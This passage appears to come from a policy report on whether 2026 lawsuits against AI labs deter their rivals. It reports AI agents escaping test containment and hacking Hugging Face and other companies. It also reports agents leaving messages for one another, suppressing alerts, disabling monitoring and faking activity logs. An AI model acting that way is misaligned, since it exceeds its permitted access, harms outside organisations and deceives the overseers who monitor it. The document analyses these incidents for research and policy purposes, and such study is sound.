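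In other respects a disaster should have more effect. More than half of the managers in the environmental survey were unaware of a severe penalty in their own state and industry, but hardly anyone running an AI lab could have missed California's suit. The Uruguayan letters suggest that fear can change conduct even when the odds don't justify it, and the Chinese study of loan guarantees found larger reactions to more prominent punishments. The implant suits are more like a rare disaster than the tax visits or the press releases are, because they followed severe injuries that few people had foreseen. They frightened companies that nobody had sued, but those companies responded by leaving the market.

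## Lawsuits against AI companies and what their rivals have done since

Like the implant suits, the lawsuits against AI companies followed severe harms that courts had little experience judging. Most are less than two years old, so researchers have hardly begun to study them. But AI labs often announce their safety changes with a date and a reason. Comparing the dates of these announcements with those of the suits shows which changes a suit could have caused.

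| Filed | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Main allegation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From October 2024 | Families | Character.AI, Google | Chatbot characters harmed teenagers | Settled in 2026 |
| From August 2025 | Families and other private plaintiffs | OpenAI, and Google in a separate case | Chatbots contributed to suicides and other harm | No reported verdict |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI, Sam Altman | They knowingly released an unsafe product | No trial yet |
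| October 14, 2026 | Eight states, each in its own court | OpenAI | It misled the public about safety and harmed young users | No trial yet |
| November 12, 2026 | Nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | They cannot control their AI systems | No trial yet |
| November 16, 2026 | California | OpenAI | It tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No trial yet |

### Suits over chatbots

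In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and other families brought similar suits. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 without publishing the terms. Rivals could see from the ruling that such a claim might reach a jury, but they could not see what a jury would have decided or what the settlement cost.

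OpenAI faces dozens of private suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Google faces a wrongful-death suit over its chatbot, Gemini.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and Altman of ignoring warnings that ChatGPT could harm users (Lyn 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Two months earlier, the state had opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. OpenAI denies that its products were connected to the shooting (Free Press Journal, *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*).

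The 42 attorneys general in Lyn's title subpoenaed OpenAI that June about matters including its treatment of minors and older people. They also wrote to Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI, warning that developers could be held accountable for chatbots that encourage crime. These rivals therefore didn't have to infer their own legal risk from what happened to OpenAI.

On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately. The states say ChatGPT's agreeable manner leads users to trust it even when it reinforces delusions or gives dangerous medical advice. They accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws and creating a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages, the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, and court orders changing how ChatGPT treats minors. Some also want OpenAI to delete personal information it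 allegedly took unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

The states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. Such a ban could affect a lab's research much more than a fine would. Rivals doing the same research would have a strong reason to worry if a court granted it, but no court has yet considered the demand.

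None of the state suits has come to trial, and reports of them mention no verdict in the private cases against OpenAI. But AI companies have seen juries find against Meta, in March 2026, over harm that its social media had done to young users. Like those cases, the states' complaint about ChatGPT accuses a company of designing a product that draws in vulnerable people.

### What companies changed for young users

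Character.AI, a defendant, made the most drastic change. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

OpenAI has added parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The release came two months after Florida sued and two months before the eight states did. The states argue that the new safeguards don't show ChatGPT is safe enough, and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents, has questioned whether they work as intended.

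Meta is a rare example of a company that changed its chatbots soon after a lawsuit against a rival. At the end of August 2025, days after a family sued OpenAI over a 16-year-old's suicide, Meta told the news site TechCrunch that it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide with teenagers or flirt with them. But two weeks earlier, Reuters had revealed internal Meta rules that allowed chatbots to have sensual conversations with children. Meta was also one of 12 companies that the California Attorney General's Office and its counterparts in other states had just warned about such conversations in a letter. The news report and the letter both concerned Meta's own conduct, so they explain the change better than the suit against OpenAI does.

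Anthropic requires its users to be adults, so suits over harm to children threaten it less. It is unclear whether the suits led Google, xAI or Microsoft to change how their chatbots treat young or distressed users. A change at Google would be poor evidence of how suits affect rivals, because Google was itself a defendant in the Character.AI cases. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would lose money if the suits hurt OpenAI.

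### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one it had built only for internal research. Agents running on these models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK.

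Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI had noticed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an alert on July 19 led the company to investigate, and it connected its agents to the break-in the next day. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman on August 3 (Mack 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On August 24, Alabama announced a subpoena, which it said was meant to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office 2026, *Attorney General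 Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

California opened its formal investigation in September and served its subpoena at the end of the month. By then it was also looking at incidents other than the Hugging Face one, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The eight states that sued in October, at least five of which had signed the August letter, also accused OpenAI of letting rogue agents threaten other companies. California filed its own suit a month later.

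California wants a court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 incidents California cites as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each Californian misled, and a million had been, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Rivals therefore can't tell from the complaint how much similar conduct would cost them.

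The complaint also allows for 100 defendants whom California may name later. If California named managers, that might alarm managers at other labs more than a penalty on the company would.

### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

OpenAI acknowledges that its models evaded its controls, that it ran these tests without the safeguards on its public products, and that it responded poorly to early warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

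California goes further, alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deceived the public about its precautions and put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on any of these claims, or on whether the testing was a public nuisance. IBTimes UK points out that the "80 known incidents" Bonta cites are the company's own reports of losing control of its agents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

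In reply to the suit, OpenAI told the Associated Press that since July it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out over a problem common to all the major labs is partly right. None of the states' suits is against Anthropic, Google or Meta over their models' break-ins. But the nonprofits sued all four companies. OpenAI's agents, unlike the other companies', also got through a barrier meant to contain them, which might justify suing OpenAI first.

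### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began changing its research before the states wrote to it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, the company says immediately after the incident it paused work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It let some of this work resume under new controls.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company now requires automated monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools during reinforcement learning or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about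 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI said it made these changes because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's safety policy had already committed it to pause development if a model reached that level of capability, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios reported on August 7, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, that the company had also slowed Astra's release. Astra was on the market by November, so the delay lasted three months at most.

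The company has been inconsistent about how much the incident influenced its new safeguards. On August 18 it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra. It did not mention the attorneys general in either explanation.

OpenAI's later disclosures raise doubts about how well the changes have worked. In October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which California cites against it. But the company kept publishing bad news while states were investigating it. In late September it disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas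 OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

The company that the states pursued made all of these changes. They are at best evidence of specific deterrence, and the company itself attributes them to the accident and to Astra.

### What Anthropic, Google and Meta changed

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, 11 days before the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. It published a fuller account of its response on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had stopped outside testers from running hacking tests on unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It then built a system that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest tests into more isolated environments and expanded its monitoring of the agents its staff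 use.

Outside testers now have to follow similar rules. They should normally keep models off the internet, check before each test that the environment is sealed, and watch the model while it works. Anthropic resumed testing with these practices in place. According to its follow-up assessment, it later added pre-release checks that directly target the behavior behind the break-ins, because its earlier checks had not revealed how serious the problem was.

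Anthropic named the July incidents and OpenAI's disclosure as its reasons, but much of its security work was older. In April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. It was worried that its models had become attractive to hackers and that its training tasks were rewarding models for cheating. A researcher who dated Anthropic's new caution to August would credit the summer's events with a trend that began in spring.

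Anthropic also softened its July claim that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By August 31 it said they reflected alignment problems too, including a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. No one had sued Anthropic over the incidents by then. The company had been studying its own records, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported on August 4 that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during another test.

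By contrast, Google confirmed only on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). The incidents happened during tests run by Irregular, an outside firm that also tested models for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Irregular says it told the relevant labs in late July. Google had informed the affected companies and federal agencies, according to RMF24's Polish report *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*.

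Google said it had not told the public about the incidents because its safety measures had worked, as Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing the incidents too late and ruling out a more serious problem too quickly.

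Google stayed silent about its own incidents for seven weeks while states were demanding records from OpenAI, as one would expect if legal pressure made rivals say less. But Anthropic published its incidents in the same period, so the pressure on OpenAI did not affect every rival the same way. Google may simply have thought its incidents were minor. Its silence also began around the time of the attorneys general's letter, so we can't compare it with how Google handled similar incidents before the threat.

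Meta said on August 5 that it was investigating an incident in which one of its models had hacked another company. Meta attributed the incident to a configuration mistake by Irregular, and Pardesi and Dey report no change to Meta's own procedures. It is impossible to say whether Meta changed anything afterwards without knowing what its investigation found. It is also unclear whether xAI or Microsoft changed how they test models or monitor agents.

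Irregular, which supplies several labs, may have made the fix that reached the most of them. The firm says it repaired all the known faults on its side weeks before Google's incidents became public, which could have made testing safer at several labs at once. A researcher who measured each lab separately would find several rivals improving together after OpenAI's disclosure, and might wrongly conclude that each had decided to be more careful, rather than that they shared a supplier.

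Release decisions are harder to compare. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable to control, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios. In August it revealed an internal model that it had no plans to release, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The lack of release plans is weak evidence of new caution, because labs also build models purely for research, including the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

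### Other pressures in the same months

Labs had many reasons to be careful in 2026 besides the suits against OpenAI. In early August, the White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss a voluntary framework for testing the cyberattack abilities of advanced models. On September 29, leaders from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a voluntary commitment to "robust internal controls".

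The commitment came within about a day of California's subpoena. The same week, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, revealed an industry-wide investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, according to Singh in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. If every lab had tightened its testing in October, no one could have told from the dates whether the commitment, the subpoena or the federal investigation had caused it.

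A lab that changes its products this winter may be preparing for new laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. The state has also passed laws on children's use of companion chatbots and on toys that contain chatbots. These laws had not yet taken effect when California served its subpoena. Europe's directive on defective software takes effect in December 2026.

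Congress put pressure directly on Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals. After Anthropic published its August account, Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic therefore had to explain its own conduct to a lawmaker, whatever happened to OpenAI.

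The labs were also worried about their own models. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development. In late November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.

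OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to avoid another scandal, but it also has reason to keep releasing products. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that market pressure would affect how long any slowdown lasted, and that several of OpenAI's leading safety staff had recently left.

### Dates and stated reasons

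The table puts the companies' announcements beside the main official steps.

| 2026 | Official or legal step | Company action |
|---|---|---|
| July 21–23 | | OpenAI discloses the break-in; Anthropic reviews its tests and stops them |
| August 3 | 15 attorneys general write to OpenAI | |
| August 5 | | Meta announces an inquiry |
| August 7–18 | | OpenAI slows Astra and announces its training pause |
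| August 24 | Alabama announces a subpoena | |
| August 31 | | Anthropic describes new controls and rules for outside testers |
| September 18 | California has opened a formal investigation | Google confirms its incidents |
| End of September | California subpoenas OpenAI; the FTC inquiry becomes public | Six companies sign a voluntary commitment |
| October 14 | Eight states sue OpenAI | |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | |

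Anthropic's new controls came at least 11 weeks before California's suit, so the suit did not cause them, but an expectation of legal trouble could have played a part. Florida had sued OpenAI by then, and the 42 attorneys general had warned Anthropic directly, so a careful lawyer there would probably have seen the danger without California's suit.

The companies' explanations can't settle the matter either. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their new test controls to the accidents, their models' abilities or their own research, and neither mentioned a lawsuit. But companies prefer to present safety as their own choice, as the managers in the environmental survey may have done. Their lawyers also have reason to edit these statements, because explaining why a fix was needed can be legally riskier than making it. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a defendant's later safety improvements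 to prove negligence, but they can consider what the defendant admitted about its earlier failings.

Announcements also miss anything that a company does quietly, such as cancelling a risky test on legal advice.

By early December, California's suit against OpenAI was less than three weeks old, hardly long enough for a rival to redesign its tests, let alone for outsiders to notice. In late November, eight days after California sued, Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back. But Axios had asked about employees' fears that the models were unsafe, and those fears would be a reason to slow down even if nobody had sued OpenAI.

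## How to test for deterrence after a serious AI incident

The court has not yet made any important rulings in California's suit against OpenAI, so researchers can plan a study now and observe how rivals respond when it does. They could use the same plan after the next accident.

### Separating the accident from the suit

The news reached OpenAI's rivals in stages. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. On August 3, 15 attorneys general told the company to preserve all material related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Companies usually read such a letter as a sign that they may be sued. By September 6, California's formal investigation was public. The state sued on November 16, and a ruling or settlement could be years away.

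A study should measure what labs changed after each of these dates. The 13 days from July 21 to August 3 are the best period for seeing what rivals learned from the accident alone. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had identified all three of its own incidents by July 24 and began notifying the affected organisations on July 27. There was already some legal pressure in this period, because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has said that his office was "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Rivals may not have known this, though they could have guessed it.

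The 105 days from August 3 to November 16 are harder to interpret, because a new safeguard could reflect what a lab learned from the accident, its expectation of a suit or some other pressure. Many of these pressures came in September. Besides the investigation, the subpoena, the federal inquiry and the White House commitment, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits on September 9, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On September 18 he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Monthly data would combine these events, so the study needs the day on which each lab made each change.

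Labs may also respond to a suit before anyone files it. Suppose a rival would adopt ten new precautions if it were certain that California would sue OpenAI, and by mid-November it puts the chance at 60%. If its response is proportional to its estimate, it adopts six precautions before the filing and four afterwards. A comparison of the weeks before and after November 16 would show only the last four of the ten.

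A court ruling would be a better test, because rivals would find it harder to predict. A dismissal could be especially informative, because it would give rivals less to fear from the state without changing what the accident had taught them about escaping agents. If they then relaxed their controls, fear of liability had probably been the reason for them. If they kept the controls, they had probably learned from the accident, although they might also keep controls that had become cheap to run.

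### Accidents that led to no suit

No state has sued over the break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models, so the responses of other labs show how an accident and its publicity can affect rivals without a state lawsuit.

But the accidents were not equally serious. In Anthropic's worst case, a model entered the systems of a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In another, a software package that a model had published ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Rivals might respond more strongly to the Hugging Face attack just because it involved hundreds of agents. Researchers should therefore score each accident on features such as the number of victims, the data taken, whether the model broke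 through a barrier, and whether the lab discovered the accident on its own. They should do this before they know whether anyone will sue, because enforcers tend to pick the worst cases.

The accidents also came too close together. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed theirs between July 21 and September 18, so a lab that changed its tests in late August could have been responding to any of the first three. The comparison will become useful only as accidents accumulate over several years and some are followed by lawsuits while others of similar severity are not.

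### Deciding which labs are exposed

Gopalan and colleagues were able to compare banks that shared a regulator with the punished bank against neighbouring banks that did not. AI labs can't be divided as clearly, because nearly every large lab has customers in California, so a study has to rank them by how exposed they are to action by the state's attorney general.

Anthropic, Google and Meta would rank high because they are based in the state and have acknowledged break-ins. Microsoft, SpaceX and the French company Mistral are based elsewhere. SpaceX is still an awkward comparison because Bonta opened an investigation in January into sexual images people had made with Grok, its subsidiary xAI's model, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Mistral is furthest from his reach but also differs most from the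 American labs in size.

Two other facts make the ranking less clear. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, so managers at other companies could think the state has power over OpenAI that it doesn't have over them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX also have the nonprofits' suit to worry about, and its effect will be easier to separate from that of California's suit if the courts rule on them at different times.

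A lab can also be more exposed to a lawsuit in one part of its work than another. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of putting safeguards on its released models but deliberately removing them during experiments and training. The suit therefore mainly concerns how labs contain and monitor agents before release. It largely doesn't cover a lab's efforts to stop customers from getting help with biological weapons, so those efforts could serve as a comparison. Protections for children would be a poor comparison because eight states sued OpenAI over them in October. Public statements about safety would also be a poor one because California accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its precautions.

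### Two comparisons at once

Researchers can combine the two kinds of exposure in a triple difference, the method Körner used on German savings banks. For example, they could list ten precautions for containing AI agents and ten for keeping models from helping with biological weapons, then count how many each lab has in place before and after the suit. The averages in the table are invented for this example.

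| Precautions in place (out of 10) | More exposed labs | Less exposed labs | Gap between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing agents in tests | 4, then 8 | 3, then 5 | 2 |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | 5, then 6 | 4, then 4 | 1 |

The more exposed labs added four precautions for containing agents. The less exposed labs added two, which all labs might have done after reading about Hugging Face, so the difference is two. But the more exposed labs also added one more precaution against biological weapons than the less exposed labs did, and the suit doesn't concern biological weapons. Something else was making them more careful in general, perhaps California's new laws. Subtracting this extra precaution from the difference leaves one that the suit might explain.

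The triple-difference method assumes that, without the suit, the gap between the two kinds of precaution would have changed equally in both groups of labs. That may not hold for the 2026 accidents, because Irregular, the outside testing firm, worked for the three most exposed labs, and its repairs would have improved containment at those labs. If the comparison started in July, this improvement would look like an effect of the suit. Researchers could avoid this by counting only the tests that labs run themselves, or by starting the comparison after the repairs.

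Labs can also move people from one job to another. If the more exposed labs had taken engineers off biological weapons to work on containment, their biological weapons score might have stayed at five. The estimate would then double to two, even though containment had improved by the same amount. If the suit instead makes a lab more careful about everything, the estimate would be too low, because the method would subtract part of the real effect.

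### What to measure

Outsiders should be able to date changes in the outcome measure for every lab, and a lab should not be able to improve its result just by rewriting a document. No available measure does well on both criteria.

| Outcome | What dates it | Could a lab change it on paper only? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Publication of each version | Yes |
| Containment described in model reports | Release of the model | Largely, since outsiders rarely see the test machines |
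| Outside testing | The tester's own records | Partly, by limiting what the tester may examine |
| Release delays | Gaps between releases, or internal plans | No, but delays have many causes |
| Incident reports required by law | Yearly state totals | Yes, by classing an incident as not reportable |
| Insurers' terms | Renewal of the policy | No, but they may reflect the insurer's fears more than the lab's care |

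Safety frameworks are the easiest evidence to collect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. That is about one a month, so even if the timing were random, there would be a 63% chance of at least one in the month after a suit. It also matters whether companies are strengthening or weakening their promises. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. A suit could therefore have a deterrent effect by stopping this weakening, even if no company made a new promise.

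The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives AI labs a reason to write vaguely. Large developers must publish a safety framework and face penalties of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. A court could more easily find that a lab had broken a promise to run hacking tests only on machines with no route to the internet than a promise to use "appropriate isolation". Researchers should therefore count only promises specific enough for an outsider to check, and record when labs remove them.

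Outside testing is a bigger commitment for a lab than a new document, but what the testers can examine matters as much as whether testing happens. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A useful record of outside testing would include the number of days covered, the systems the testers could reach and any subjects they agreed to avoid.

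Delaying a release is expensive, so a lab is unlikely to do it just for appearances. But outsiders usually see only the release date, not the date the lab had planned. A model might come out late because of a shortage of computing power or a poor training run, or early because a rival had just released one.

To test for deterrence, researchers need to know how many accidents occur per test run. A lab that runs half as many hacking tests will probably have about half as many escapes, even if each test is as dangerous as before. Anthropic counted the test runs it reviewed in July, so labs can evidently count their runs. If they published the number each quarter, researchers could tell whether accidents fell because testing became safer or because labs did less of it.

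### What California's law makes labs report

SB 53 seems the obvious source of comparable data, because it requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

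The law defines incidents narrowly. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the emergency office testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that the Anthropic and Meta incidents fell outside the law too. The official's reading is debatable, since METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Still, labs now know how the state interprets the law.

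The public would not see the reports anyway, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. It also exempts the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers normally send every three months. The emergency office and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual report, but its totals will be anonymised, so nobody could use them to compare Anthropic with Microsoft. Because of how the law defines an incident, the total could be zero even if there had been dozens of break-ins.

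Large developers must publish a report with each new model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Labs may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full versions for five years, so a court might later see material that researchers cannot.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy and urges California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state could help researchers without naming any lab. Each report must already state whether the incident involved a lab's internal use of its own model, so the emergency office could publish how many incidents did and did not, and how many labs had filed reports.

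The rules may also change during a study. On August 22 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. If lawmakers also made such incidents reportable, the official count could jump even if labs had become safer. Researchers can prepare by classifying every known incident under both the old and proposed definitions. Illinois has passed a law requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The audits could supply new data, but comparing Illinois with other states would show little because the same labs serve all of them.

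### When labs disclose less

If labs announce fewer incidents after California's suit, they could be having fewer incidents or disclosing fewer of them. Some listed companies with weak accounts disclosed less after shareholders sued a peer. In July, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI did not mean that their models had never escaped, and within two months Meta and Google had both acknowledged break-ins.

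Researchers can learn more by listing the accidents that labs disclosed separately from those that victims, journalists or outside investigators found. Suppose that in the year before a suit the labs disclose ten accidents and outsiders find eight, with four on both lists. Outsiders have found 40% of the disclosed accidents. If they also found 40% of the undisclosed ones, their eight imply a total of 20. In the year after the suit the labs disclose only five, two of which outsiders also find. If outsiders find eight accidents in all, the estimated total is still 20 and the labs have become more secretive. If outsiders find only four, the estimated total falls to ten and testing has probably become safer or rarer.

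This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that an accident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Labs can easily violate that assumption. Google, for example, confirmed its incidents only after a newspaper had reported them. If, after a suit, labs disclosed only what outsiders had already found, all five accidents they disclosed would be on both lists, and the estimated total would drop from 20 to eight even if the actual number hadn't changed. The lists should therefore record who reported each accident first, and the calculation should leave out any disclosure a lab made only after someone else had found the accident.

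### Six labs are very few

Even with good measures, a study of the leading labs would have few to compare. Suppose it follows six peers of OpenAI (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and SpaceX) and finds that containment improved more at the exposed ones. A common way to test whether chance could explain this is to recalculate the gap for every possible choice of which labs were exposed. The p-value is the share of those choices that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, and researchers conventionally want it to be 0.05 or lower.

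If only Anthropic counts as exposed, there are six ways to choose the exposed lab. Even if Anthropic improved more than every other lab, the p-value would be 1/6, or about 0.17, which misses the usual 0.05 standard. If Anthropic, Google and Meta all count as exposed, there are 20 ways to choose three labs from six, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The study reaches it only if all three improved more than each of the other labs. These p-values are one-sided, meaning they count only gaps in the expected direction. If the test also allowed for labs becoming less careful, the lowest possible p-value with three exposed labs would be 0.10.

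Such a study would usually miss a real effect. Suppose the suit gives each exposed lab an independent 70% chance of tightening its tests, and the other three labs never change. The chance that all three exposed labs tighten their tests is only 34%. If two of them do, four of the 20 ways to choose three labs from the six give a gap at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.20.

Adding labs quickly reduces the lowest p-value the test can produce, which is 1/70 with four exposed labs out of eight. But the extra labs would be smaller and further from the frontier, and many would have no duty to publish a framework under SB 53, so the study would have less information about them. The test also treats every lab as equally likely to be exposed, which isn't true, so even a low p-value would be only a guide.

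Even hundreds of observations from one lab do not make up for having few labs with different exposure. If a lab has ten recorded precautions and the suit targets five, there are 252 ways to choose five from ten, so the p-value would be 1/252 if the five targeted precautions improved most. But this would show only that the lab improved what the suit was about. The Hugging Face accident involved the same precautions, so a lab that had never heard of the suit could produce the same result by responding to the accident.

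### Evidence from inside the labs

More precise dates can show whether safety work began before a lawsuit, which more observations alone cannot. Programmers save each change to their code as a commit, which records who made it and when. If a lab announced a new containment system in January 2027 but its first commit was dated July 25, 2026, before the suit, then the suit did not start the work, though it might have sped it up. Some testing tools are public, so anyone can read their commit history. For private code, a lab could let an outside auditor confirm the dates without publishing it.

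Interviews could show what people expected at each stage. Researchers should ask security staff what they changed and when before mentioning any lawsuit, because people who know the study's purpose may give the reason they think the researchers expect. Insurers could say when they added a question about agent testing to their forms or raised prices, and they have less reason than the labs to make the labs look good. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, but it does not protect them when they talk to academics, so interviewees would need strict confidentiality.

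Court discovery, in which the parties can demand documents from each other, may produce the best records. California alleges that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with little beyond public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Discovery could reveal when OpenAI first considered each safeguard and whether its lawyers had asked for it. It would reveal less about rivals, who are not parties to the case, although either side can seek documents from them. A settlement could end discovery early, and a judge may seal the documents.

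Experiments with managers could separate the effect of an accident from the effect of a lawsuit, which events in 2026 did not. Researchers might recruit 600 managers at software companies and randomly give each of them one of four accounts of the same escaped AI agent, in which the authorities do nothing, investigate, sue, or sue and win a large settlement. Each manager would then divide a budget among better containment, faster release and legal advice on what to disclose, and decide how many tests to run. With 150 managers in each group and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points in their answers, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about eight points between groups. Managers may choose differently when their own company's money is at stake, and few of those recruited would have experience running a frontier lab.

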